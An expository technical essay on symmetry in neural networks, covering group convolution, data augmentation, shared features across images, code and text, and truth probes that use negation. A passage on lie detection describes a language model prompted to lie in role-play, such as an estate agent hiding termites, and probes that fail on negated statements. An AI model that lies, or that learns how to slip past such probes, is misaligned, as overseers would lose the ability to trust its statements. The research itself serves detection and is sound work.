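1. The designer knows the transformations in advance. The weights have to be tied together before training starts, which is impossible without a description of the group. An event and the news articles about it fail this condition.
2. Every transformation has an inverse. Turning a photograph into a sketch has none.
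3. The transformations act on the raw input, so that anyone who has the original numbers can calculate the transformed ones. When a dog turns round to face away from the camera, it undergoes a simple rotation in space, but nobody can calculate the new photograph from the old one, which doesn't show the dog's back.
4. The transformations are harmless to the label. A half-turn fails this test for 6 and 9.

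Rotating a dog photograph by quarter-turns meets all four conditions. Most of the encoding changes that Ruthenis wants a detector to handle, such as paraphrasing a text or rewriting a program in another language, fail at least one.

### Why transforming the feature maps is not enough

Building a group into a network means training a new network. It would be more convenient to pass the transformed image through the first few layers of a standard convolutional network and then undo the transformation on the feature maps. Researchers have tried this with several designs. The best known is the spatial transformer, a module that estimates how to shift, turn or rescale its input, and its inventors said it could go anywhere in a network. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues, 2020) proves that the approach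 cannot give invariance to scaling or shear, even if the module is given the exact transformation applied to the image.

For example, the detector for two adjacent white pixels from the previous case gives 0 everywhere for a single white pixel. If the image is doubled in size, that pixel becomes two adjacent ones and the detector fires. Shrinking the output map cannot undo this, because shrinking only moves numbers around and the original map contains only zeros.

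The general proof for one layer has three steps. First, the only transformation of the feature map that could work is the inverse of the one applied to the image, since any other would compare features computed from different parts of the scene. Second, transforming the image, applying a filter and transforming the result back is the same as applying a transformed filter to the original image, up to a constant factor. Third, this matches the original output for every image only if the transformed filter is identical to the original. Stretching a filter of limited size always changes it, which rules out scaling and shear. For deeper networks, Jansson and colleagues replace the filter with the whole computation that produces one entry of the feature map, and show that this computation would already have to be invariant.

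Rotation is a partial exception because a filter can be round, but a round filter cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one, and later layers usually need that information. With ordinary filters, rotating the feature maps back fails for a different reason. Jansson and colleagues imagine a network with one channel for the letter W and another for M. When a W is turned upside down, the M channel responds. Rotating the maps back moves the response to the right place but leaves it in the M channel. Group convolution avoids this by tracking which channels are rotated copies of each other, so the channels can change places as well. The other remedy is to undo the transformation on the input image before the first layer, which requires finding out what it was.

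### Rotated features that nobody designed

Ordinary networks often develop something like this structure by themselves. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet without any built-in rotations. They found ten neurons that detect curves, each tuned to a different orientation. When they rotated images that activated one of these neurons, the others fired in turn, as expected if the neurons were rotated copies of one another. They found similar families of detectors for lines, edges, and boundaries between coarse and fine texture. Other families detect the same feature at different sizes or in different colours.

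A curve detector in one layer received positive weights from earlier curve detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation, and this pattern rotated from one curve detector to the next. The weights therefore approximately followed the rule W[gi, gj] = W[i, j], though nobody had imposed it during training. Olah and colleagues then trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It developed similar detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attributed to a lack of tuning, so the experiment shows only that the two kinds of network learn similar features.

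In these natural symmetries, some families lack a member, and others do not form a group at all. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become frequent. This fits the training photographs, in which dogs face both ways but are rarely upside down. Olah and colleagues found at least some equivariance in every network they studied that had been trained on natural images.

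Both sides of the debate over built-in symmetry can cite this finding. It suggests that training can discover a useful symmetry without help, but an ordinary network has to learn each of the ten curve detectors separately, whereas a network with built-in rotations would learn one and copy it.

### Building symmetry in or learning it

Instead of building a symmetry into a network, researchers can use data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of its examples. Supporters of this approach can point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A protein is the same molecule however it is turned, so the symmetry is exact. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the second version used a module that was equivariant to rotations and shifts in three dimensions. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular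 interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) dropped the equivariant design and relied on augmentation.

*Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that AlphaFold 2 attached a reference frame to each amino acid, while AlphaFold 3 works directly on the raw coordinates of atoms. This change lets AlphaFold 3 handle DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules in the same way as proteins. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in symmetry. But many other parts of the system changed at the same time, so it is unclear whether an equivariant version would have done better with the same resources.

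Augmentation also requires only a way to produce transformed examples with correct labels. Unlike in the recipe, the transformations don't have to be invertible or form a group. For example, one can train a dog detector on sketches made from photographs, even though no layer could build in the relation between a photograph and its sketch.

The case for building symmetry in rests on controlled comparisons. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide in a simulator. They compared a standard transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in space, and varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. With C operations spent in the best way, the test errors followed

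standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's across the range of compute budgets, even though both networks had practically unlimited data. By the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. Taken literally, the formulas also imply that the equivariant network's advantage shrank from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to show whether this trend is real.

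Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping compute fixed. With little data, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant network. Augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times, each time in a new orientation. When it trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

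These results come from one task, and the largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of the largest language models of the time. The study also counts idealised operations, whereas a company choosing a design pays for hours of training. The equivariant transformer breaks its work into many small operations that current hardware runs inefficiently, and the study notes that two networks with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time.

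A second test comes from neural force fields, which are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists use them to simulate molecules and materials. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that equivariant networks improved faster than non-equivariant ones as compute grew, so the gap widened. Networks whose internal features carry more detailed directional information improved fastest. This held whether they measured compute in operations or in training time, which partly answers the objection about hardware. They conclude that designers should not rely on a network to learn such a basic symmetry, especially at large scale.

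This is a stronger claim than Brehmer and colleagues made, because a better exponent matters more as computers get cheaper, while a constant factor of two matters less. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so each result may hold for its own case.

The opposing approach has also produced good results on force fields. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) presents TransIP, which has no symmetry built into its design. During training, an additional network learns how TransIP's internal representation should change when the molecule is rotated. Larger versions of TransIP performed better on every measure. The paper also reports that trained models that followed the symmetry more closely made better predictions, with the error in energy falling almost in proportion to the equivariance error. Researchers on both sides therefore agree that a force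 field should end up nearly equivariant, but disagree about the most efficient way to achieve this.

A smaller study, *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (Navarro and Wilkinson, 2026), supports building the symmetry in. Navarro and Wilkinson trained networks to estimate how the rod-shaped molecules in a simulated liquid crystal line up. The answer is a pair of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. If all the molecules turn by an angle α, the arrow turns by 2α, so a half-turn of the molecules leaves it unchanged, as it should because the two ends of each rod are alike. On a square grid, only multiples of a quarter-turn carry every pixel exactly onto another pixel, so they approximated finer rotations by rearranging the pixels inside a circle. They built networks for groups of between 4 and 256 rotations. These networks had lower errors than ordinary ones with about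 as many weights, with or without augmentation, and the error decreased as the group grew. They also did better on molecular arrangements unlike those in training.

On this evidence, building in a symmetry is a good choice when the symmetry is exact and known, especially when data are scarce or the detector will be used on unfamiliar inputs. Augmentation can match its accuracy on familiar data and is easier to combine with standard hardware and mixed types of input. However, the experiments with shifted images showed that augmentation does not guarantee the symmetry.

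### Approximate equivariance

Many symmetries hold only roughly. Water in a tank would behave the same way in every direction if not for gravity and the walls. A strictly equivariant network cannot represent such exceptions unless the designer supplies the direction of gravity as an input, and an ordinary network has to learn the near-symmetry from scratch. Approximately equivariant networks start from the symmetry and can depart from it during training.

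In 2022 Wang, Walters and Yu proposed a method called relaxed group convolution. In its simplest form, each turned copy of a filter gets its own trainable multiplier:

y(p, s) = a(s) Σ_q x(q) w(s⁻¹(q − p)).

Here p is a position, q runs over the pixels, s is one of the four turns, and a(s) is the multiplier. If all four multipliers are equal, this is an ordinary group convolution. A more flexible version sums several such terms, each with its own filter and multipliers.

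In *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution*, Wang, Hofgard and colleagues (2024) proved that multipliers that start equal become unequal only when the data require it. If a network learns to map one image to another, it stays equivariant to the rotations that leave both images unchanged. They demonstrated this with three small tasks. When a network learned to map a square to a square, the four multipliers stayed equal. When it learned to stretch the square into a rectangle, the multipliers for no turn and a half-turn stayed equal, as did those for the two quarter-turns, but the two pairs differed. This matches the symmetry of a rectangle, which looks the same after a half-turn but not after a quarter-turn. When the target was an irregular shape, all four multipliers differed.

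The multipliers can thus show which symmetries a dataset has. Wang and colleagues used them to study barium titanate, a crystal whose structure is cubic at high temperatures. When it cools to about 120 °C, the titanium ion moves away from the centre and the crystal loses some of its symmetries. Their relaxed networks also sharpened coarse simulations of fluid flow better than both strictly equivariant networks and networks with no built-in symmetry. The theory is less complete for large datasets, which networks process in small batches. The proof for that case assumes a convex loss function, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The loss functions of deep networks are generally not convex.

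Relaxed group convolution, Romero and Lohit's networks, and the adjustable position code for shifts all give up the exact guarantee. A network that can depart from a symmetry may do so on an input where it should have kept it.

These methods also relax only the requirement that the transformations leave the label unchanged. A designer who is unsure which symmetries hold can start with a large group and let training discard the symmetries that don't fit, but must still supply a group whose members have inverses and act on the raw input. No setting of the multipliers will capture the relation between a photograph of an eye and a drawing of one.

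## An eye in a drawing, in code and in a sentence

A fixed rule for moving or recolouring pixels cannot turn photographs into the names of what they show, because the right word depends on the content of each photograph. A program that turned photographs of eyes into the word "eye" would already have to recognise eyes, so the method used for rotations would require the detector it was meant to produce. The transformation also has no inverse, because the same word fits photographs of brown eyes and blue eyes.

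One could still build an artificial group by swapping one photograph of an eye with one picture of the word "eye". Swapping twice restores the original images, so the swap and the identity form a group, but this gives no rule for other photographs. If every possible swap is allowed, the only invariant detectors are those that give the same output for every image. A detector that fires on both the photograph and the word therefore has to learn the connection from data.

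### One feature, three encodings

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, looked for such connections inside Claude, their employer Anthropic's family of language models. They used three encodings of a face. The first was ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters in which an @ can stand for an eye. The second was SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as a list of shapes, where one line might specify a black circle of radius 5 at a given position. The third was prose. Claude drew the faces, and the researchers removed every comment or label that might identify a face or its parts.

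They then ran the faces through Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined its features with a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer. One feature fired on the @ signs, on the small circles in the SVG code, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. The three kinds of input have almost no characters in common, but all of them are text, and the study did not test photographs.

Tarng and colleagues found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base version of Sonnet 4.5, before it was trained to be an assistant, the same eye, nose and mouth features fired on an SVG dog and on the ASCII face.

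The eye feature depends on context. An @ by itself does not activate it, which makes sense because most @ signs are in email addresses. It does activate when there is an underscore for the top of the head, a line of slashes for the forehead and two @ signs. In SVG, the feature needs only a circle for the outline of the face.

The researchers tested whether such features also influence what the model draws by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley and asked for a drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew a near copy with a slightly lower smile. Steering negatively on a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and steering at about half that strength produced a straight mouth. Steering the same feature also turned the ASCII smile into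 a frown. Steering positively on a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

They had chosen these features by their activity on plain sentences about smiles or cats, so features found in prose changed drawings in code. This is better evidence of a shared concept than activity alone, which could be a side effect that the model never uses. However, the features that steered best make the model more likely to produce a particular word, and features that respond to a concept in the input, as the eye feature does, were less effective. The frowns therefore don't show that the model uses the eye feature when it draws eyes.

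### When the features go silent

When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the lines that establish the face, the eye feature in Haiku stopped activating, even though the rest of the face was complete. This is only partly a failure, because an ASCII face with its eyes above its head is a different picture. Moving the eyes can also change an SVG picture, because software paints the shapes in the order the file lists them, so a face filled with yellow covers any eyes listed before it.

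A hand-drawn dog is a cleaner test. Its file listed the circle for the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature fired. When the researchers moved that circle after the eyes in the code, a nose feature appeared. If the nose and eyes do not overlap, the picture is the same in either order, so reordering those lines of code is a symmetry of the concept "nose", but the feature violates f(gx) = f(x).

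This symmetry meets all four conditions of the recipe, unlike the step from a photograph to a word. A designer can list the reorderings in advance, undo them and apply them directly to the file, and they don't change the correct label. Four shapes that don't overlap can come in 24 orders, so one could run the model on all of them and average the feature's activity. The model itself does not have the symmetry because its activations at any line depend only on that line and the ones before it. When the nose comes first, little in the preceding code distinguishes it from any other circle. More training can't fix this because the missing context comes later in the file. A detector could avoid this limit by reading the activations at the end of the file.

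The features also fired in the wrong places. On a dog that Claude had drawn, the eye feature responded to the ears and nose as well as the eyes. After the researchers moved the code for the mouth's curves away from the code for the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar and more weakly on the bell. They compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. A red rounded rectangle could well be a mouth in another drawing, but this file still contained the actual mouth.

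It is also unclear how much superficial details matter. Tarng and colleagues report that the eye feature is sensitive to the colour of the circles, the size of the frame and the number of characters in each line of ASCII art, but they also describe the features as resilient to changes in colour and radius. They give no failure rates, which would settle the question. The Anthropic team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. The study shows that shared features exist and gives examples of their failures, but it doesn't measure how common shared features are.

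### Concept cells and CLIP

Neuroscientists had found similar detectors in people two decades earlier. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients with electrodes in their brains. Their 2005 paper, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, describes neurons that fired for very different pictures of the same person, landmark or object, and in some cases for the written name. Such neurons are now known as concept cells. According to *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), one responded to the actress, to images of her as Catwoman and to the letters of her name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes later work on a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name.

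Concept cells also make mistakes. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a neuron that fired for pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. The same neuron also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Most neurons that respond to only one picture do not respond to the written name of what it shows. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units (single neurons or small clusters) that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of these, or 27%, also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala but 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

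In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One neuron fired for photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". This made the model easy to mislead. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

The label causes the same kind of problem as 6 and 9, since a neuron that responds equally to an iPod and to the word "iPod" does not show which was in the picture. CLIP's training data probably made this worse. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that about half of the training images contain written text and that most of their captions repeat it, so reading the label was often a good way to find the right caption during training.

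### Training on pairs

CLIP learns from images paired with their captions, using a method called contrastive learning. It has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector u and one that turns a caption into a vector v of the same length. In each training step, the image encoder receives a batch of images and the text encoder receives their captions. For an image whose own caption has the vector v₁, the loss is

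L = −log [exp(u·v₁) / Σₖ exp(u·vₖ)],

where k runs over all captions in the batch. (CLIP also rescales the products and adds the same loss with images and captions exchanged.) Suppose there are three captions, and their products with u are 3 for the correct one and 1 and 0 for the others. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the correct caption scored only 1, the loss would be 0.86. Training therefore pulls the vectors of a photograph and its caption together and pushes other captions away.

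The pairs replace the group used in the recipe for rotations. Instead of a rule g that applies to every input, the designer supplies millions of pairs of inputs that should receive similar outputs. The designer no longer needs an inverse or a formula, but nothing guarantees that the network will work on a pair unlike those in its training data. Training also does little to make the network encode what captions leave out. Karki and colleagues found that CLIP was better at matching pictures of fruit to descriptions of number or size than to descriptions of position, such as "an apple to the right of a banana". They suggest that captions on the web rarely specify direction.

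Their main experiment tests whether the captions cause the shared features. They turned the names of 143 kinds of object into images of text and passed these through the same image encoder as photographs of the objects. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the photographs and tested it on the words, then did the reverse. In a version of CLIP with about a billion weights, the classifiers transferred well only in the last tenth of the network, although photographs were recognisable from about 40% of the way through and words from about 60%. Two networks of similar size, trained on the same images without captions, learned to recognise photographs and words separately, but their classifiers barely transferred at any layer.

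CLIP's late convergence fits its loss, which compares only the final vectors and doesn't require agreement in earlier layers. The researchers also checked that CLIP wasn't just matching spellings. In the early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about as similar to the word "house" as to "horse", but in the deepest layers it was more similar to "horse".

Captions are not strictly necessary, however. A network with 7 billion weights, trained on 8 billion images without captions, showed some transfer between photographs and words. The smaller networks were also trained on fewer images, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

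Even in CLIP, not every feature is shared. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted features by how strongly images activate them compared with text. For example, a feature for repeating patterns responded mainly to images, and one for strong emotion responded mainly to text. They describe most features as cross-modal, including some for outdoor scenes. But they count a feature as cross-modal if its ratio of image to text activation is within one standard deviation of the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of features would meet that criterion whatever the average was, so the examples are better evidence of shared features than the majority is.

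Claude's shared eye feature needs a different explanation, since ordinary language-model training has no loss that compares two versions of a face. The model learns to predict the next token. A mouth is likely to follow two eyes in ASCII art, in SVG and in written descriptions in different languages, so one feature for eyes can improve predictions in all of them. Training text also contains drawing code with comments that name the parts. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Tarng and colleagues have not yet investigated how the features become active.

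### Where image and text features meet

Many current models that answer questions about images join a vision encoder to a language model. A small connector converts the encoder's output into image tokens that the language model processes alongside the text. A detector fitted to text in the language model can work on images only at layers where text and image tokens represent a concept in the same way.

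Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, located these layers in a model where they trained only the connector, so the language model, a small version of Google's Gemma 2, kept the features it had learned from text. They applied text-trained sparse autoencoders to the image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture. The match became good at about layer 18 of 26.

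An informal study by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues examined single concepts in another model based on Gemma. At the input, photographs of dolphins activated features for cooking recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, a feature for underwater animals was among the strongest for 88 of 100 photographs. But at layer 12, 89 of 100 photographs of clouds activated a feature described as cloud computing. If that automatically generated description is correct, the feature connected the encodings through the word "cloud" rather than through a shared concept.

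In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also found that features combining visual content with meaning appeared late, only from about layer 20 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. When they suppressed the model's visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, its answer about a picture of Mars changed to Earth. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that this integration happens in the final layers of PaliGemma, an 18-layer model.

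Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reached a different conclusion about the same Gemma 3 model. They took the activation vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activations pointed in a similar direction. Then they asked GPT-5 what the image showed. From the images made using layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and 70% of the seasons, but almost none of the famous people.

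GPT-5 had been told the category, which made guessing easier. A random guess among four seasons, for example, is right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images also contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing. Even so, it is hard to explain why the animals were recognisable unless some visual information is already aligned with text at layer 1. Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 in Gemma but not in InternVL 3, so findings about a particular layer don't apply to every model.

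Part of the disagreement may come from comparing image tokens with text at the wrong layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with representations of many words in sentences, recorded at several layers of the language model. Image tokens at the input and in early layers were most similar to text from middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. This makes sense because a vision network processes an image before it reaches the language model, while a word arrives unprocessed. A detector trained on text may therefore have to be applied at a different layer when the concept arrives as an image. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with the *LatentLens* method, against 32% and 24% for two older methods that compare image tokens with the model's input or output vocabulary.

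Whether image tokens merge with text also depends on the model's design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that they merge gradually when they enter at the input, but stay separate at every depth when the model receives them layer by layer.

Similarity between image and text activations can also mislead. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced the image tokens in 13 models with random noise of the same magnitude. Accuracy on questions about the images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard similarity measures could not reliably distinguish the noise from the real images. The researchers traced this to the weights that image and text tokens share inside the language model, which push both towards the same few directions whatever they contain. Anyone who claims that a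 detector recognises an eye in both a photograph and a sentence should therefore check that it stops firing when noise replaces the photograph.

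## A true statement reworded, negated and translated

"The moon orbits the Earth" stays true when someone rewords it or translates it into German, so a truth detector should give every version the same score. Inserting "not" should reverse the score. If f(x) is the detector's probability that a statement x is true, and g negates the statement, the equivariance rule becomes

f(gx) = 1 − f(x).

Negating a statement twice restores its meaning, so negation and the identity form a group with two elements. Anyone can negate a simple sentence without knowing whether it is true, so a designer can impose this symmetry on a truth detector without labelled examples.

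### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses negation to train a probe. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, it creates a text x⁺ that ends with the answer "Yes" and a text x⁻ that ends with "No". Exactly one of them is true. A language model processes both, and CCS records the activations at the last token of each.

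The two sets of activations differ in an unhelpful way, because one text always ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe p to minimise the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]².

The first term is the squared equivariance error for the pair. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. The second term is zero only when one of the outputs is 0. A probe that always outputs 0 would make it zero, but the first term penalises such a probe.

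Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the version ending in "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Other outputs give:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
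| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which counts as a yes.

The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe is right about cats and the other is wrong. CCS can sort questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues used the score of whichever labelling was more accurate, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

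Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that test, the activations contained correct answers that the model did not output.

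### Other features that flip

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h(q) be 1 if question q does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Its outputs are 1 and 0 for animal questions and 0 and 1 for all others. These are the last two rows of the table, so the probe satisfies the negation rule and the loss is zero for every pair. The averaged answer is h(q), which does not depend on the truth, so the probe answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?", "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" and "no" to "Is Paris in France?"

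Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can change any such probe's answers to any other set of answers without changing its loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute an arbitrary h from the activations, and training could favour a truth-detecting probe for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran experiments. In one, they used CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many training runs, the probe perfectly separated the prompts containing "Banana" from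 those containing "Shed".

Real datasets wouldn't contain such words, but opinions are common in ordinary text. In a second experiment, each prompt included a statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the text.

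It is also unclear whether the loss was responsible for CCS's successes. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, who found that simply taking the direction along which the normalised pairs differ most, a standard statistical method, is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying difficulty: subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent one is not necessarily knowledge.

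Sometimes the subtraction doesn't even remove the first difference. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied CCS to factual sentences and their negations, using a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Its loss was low because it had learned to detect negation, but its accuracy was 55%. This probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it could use differences that remain when the two groups' averages match. A linear probe could not have separated the groups completely, because after the subtraction its weighted sum w·x averages zero over each group.

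The negation rule does exclude some features. Let truth τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let polarity s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Negating a sentence flips the sign of both, so either feature can satisfy the CCS loss, but it leaves their product τs unchanged, so the loss rules out τs. In probes trained with labels, τs was the feature that caused trouble.

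### Labelled probes and the word "not"

Labels rule out features like Banana, as long as these are unrelated to truth in the training data. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks on labelled statements and found that they worked on new topics. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the Llama model and then tested the probes on negated statements:

| Test statements | Accuracy, depending on layer |
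|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| The same kind of facts, negated | 37–41% |
| Negated facts, with more training data | 53–60% |

For the last row, the training data included the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but performance was still poor. An accuracy below 50% means the probes often gave "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same answer as "The earth orbits the sun".

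Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed". More labels would only partly solve this problem, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and for those statements truth and common belief rarely differ.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), argued that sufficiently large models do represent truth along a line in activation space. Probes that they trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on other topics, while probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the difference using two directions. They approximated the activation vector of a statement as

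a = μ + τ t_G + τs t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity. The general direction t_G tracks truth, and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P tracks truth multiplied by polarity.

For affirmative statements, s = 1 and the part that depends on truth is τ(t_G + t_P). A probe trained only on these statements will therefore learn roughly the direction t_G + t_P. For a negated statement, the corresponding part is τ(t_G − t_P), and the probe's score for it is

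(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical elements and Spanish words, and their negations. They left out one topic at a time for testing. Along t_G, AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

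They then built a classifier, TTPD, that uses t_G and a polarity direction, and compared it with three other methods. All were trained on both affirmative and negated statements. For a harder test, LLaMA3-8B played characters such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and the classifiers had to separate its lies from its honest replies.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
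|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference between average true and false activations | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did just as well as TTPD on familiar kinds of statement but much worse on the role-play. However, the role-play comparison used only 104 unambiguous replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand. TTPD also misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false. The direction it had learned, t_G, ranked the city statements perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from the other topics was wrong for cities.

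A simple baseline shows that a probe's success may have little to do with truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", then tested it on statements with "smaller". Its accuracy was 0%, as expected if it had learned which numbers usually come first in a true statement. On the same transfer, Marks and Tegmark's probes got 7% in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The choice of training statements mattered a great deal, since TTPD, which had trained on affirmative and negated statements but no numerical comparisons, correctly classified 98–99% of both the "larger" and the "smaller" statements.

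Whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements about cities. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

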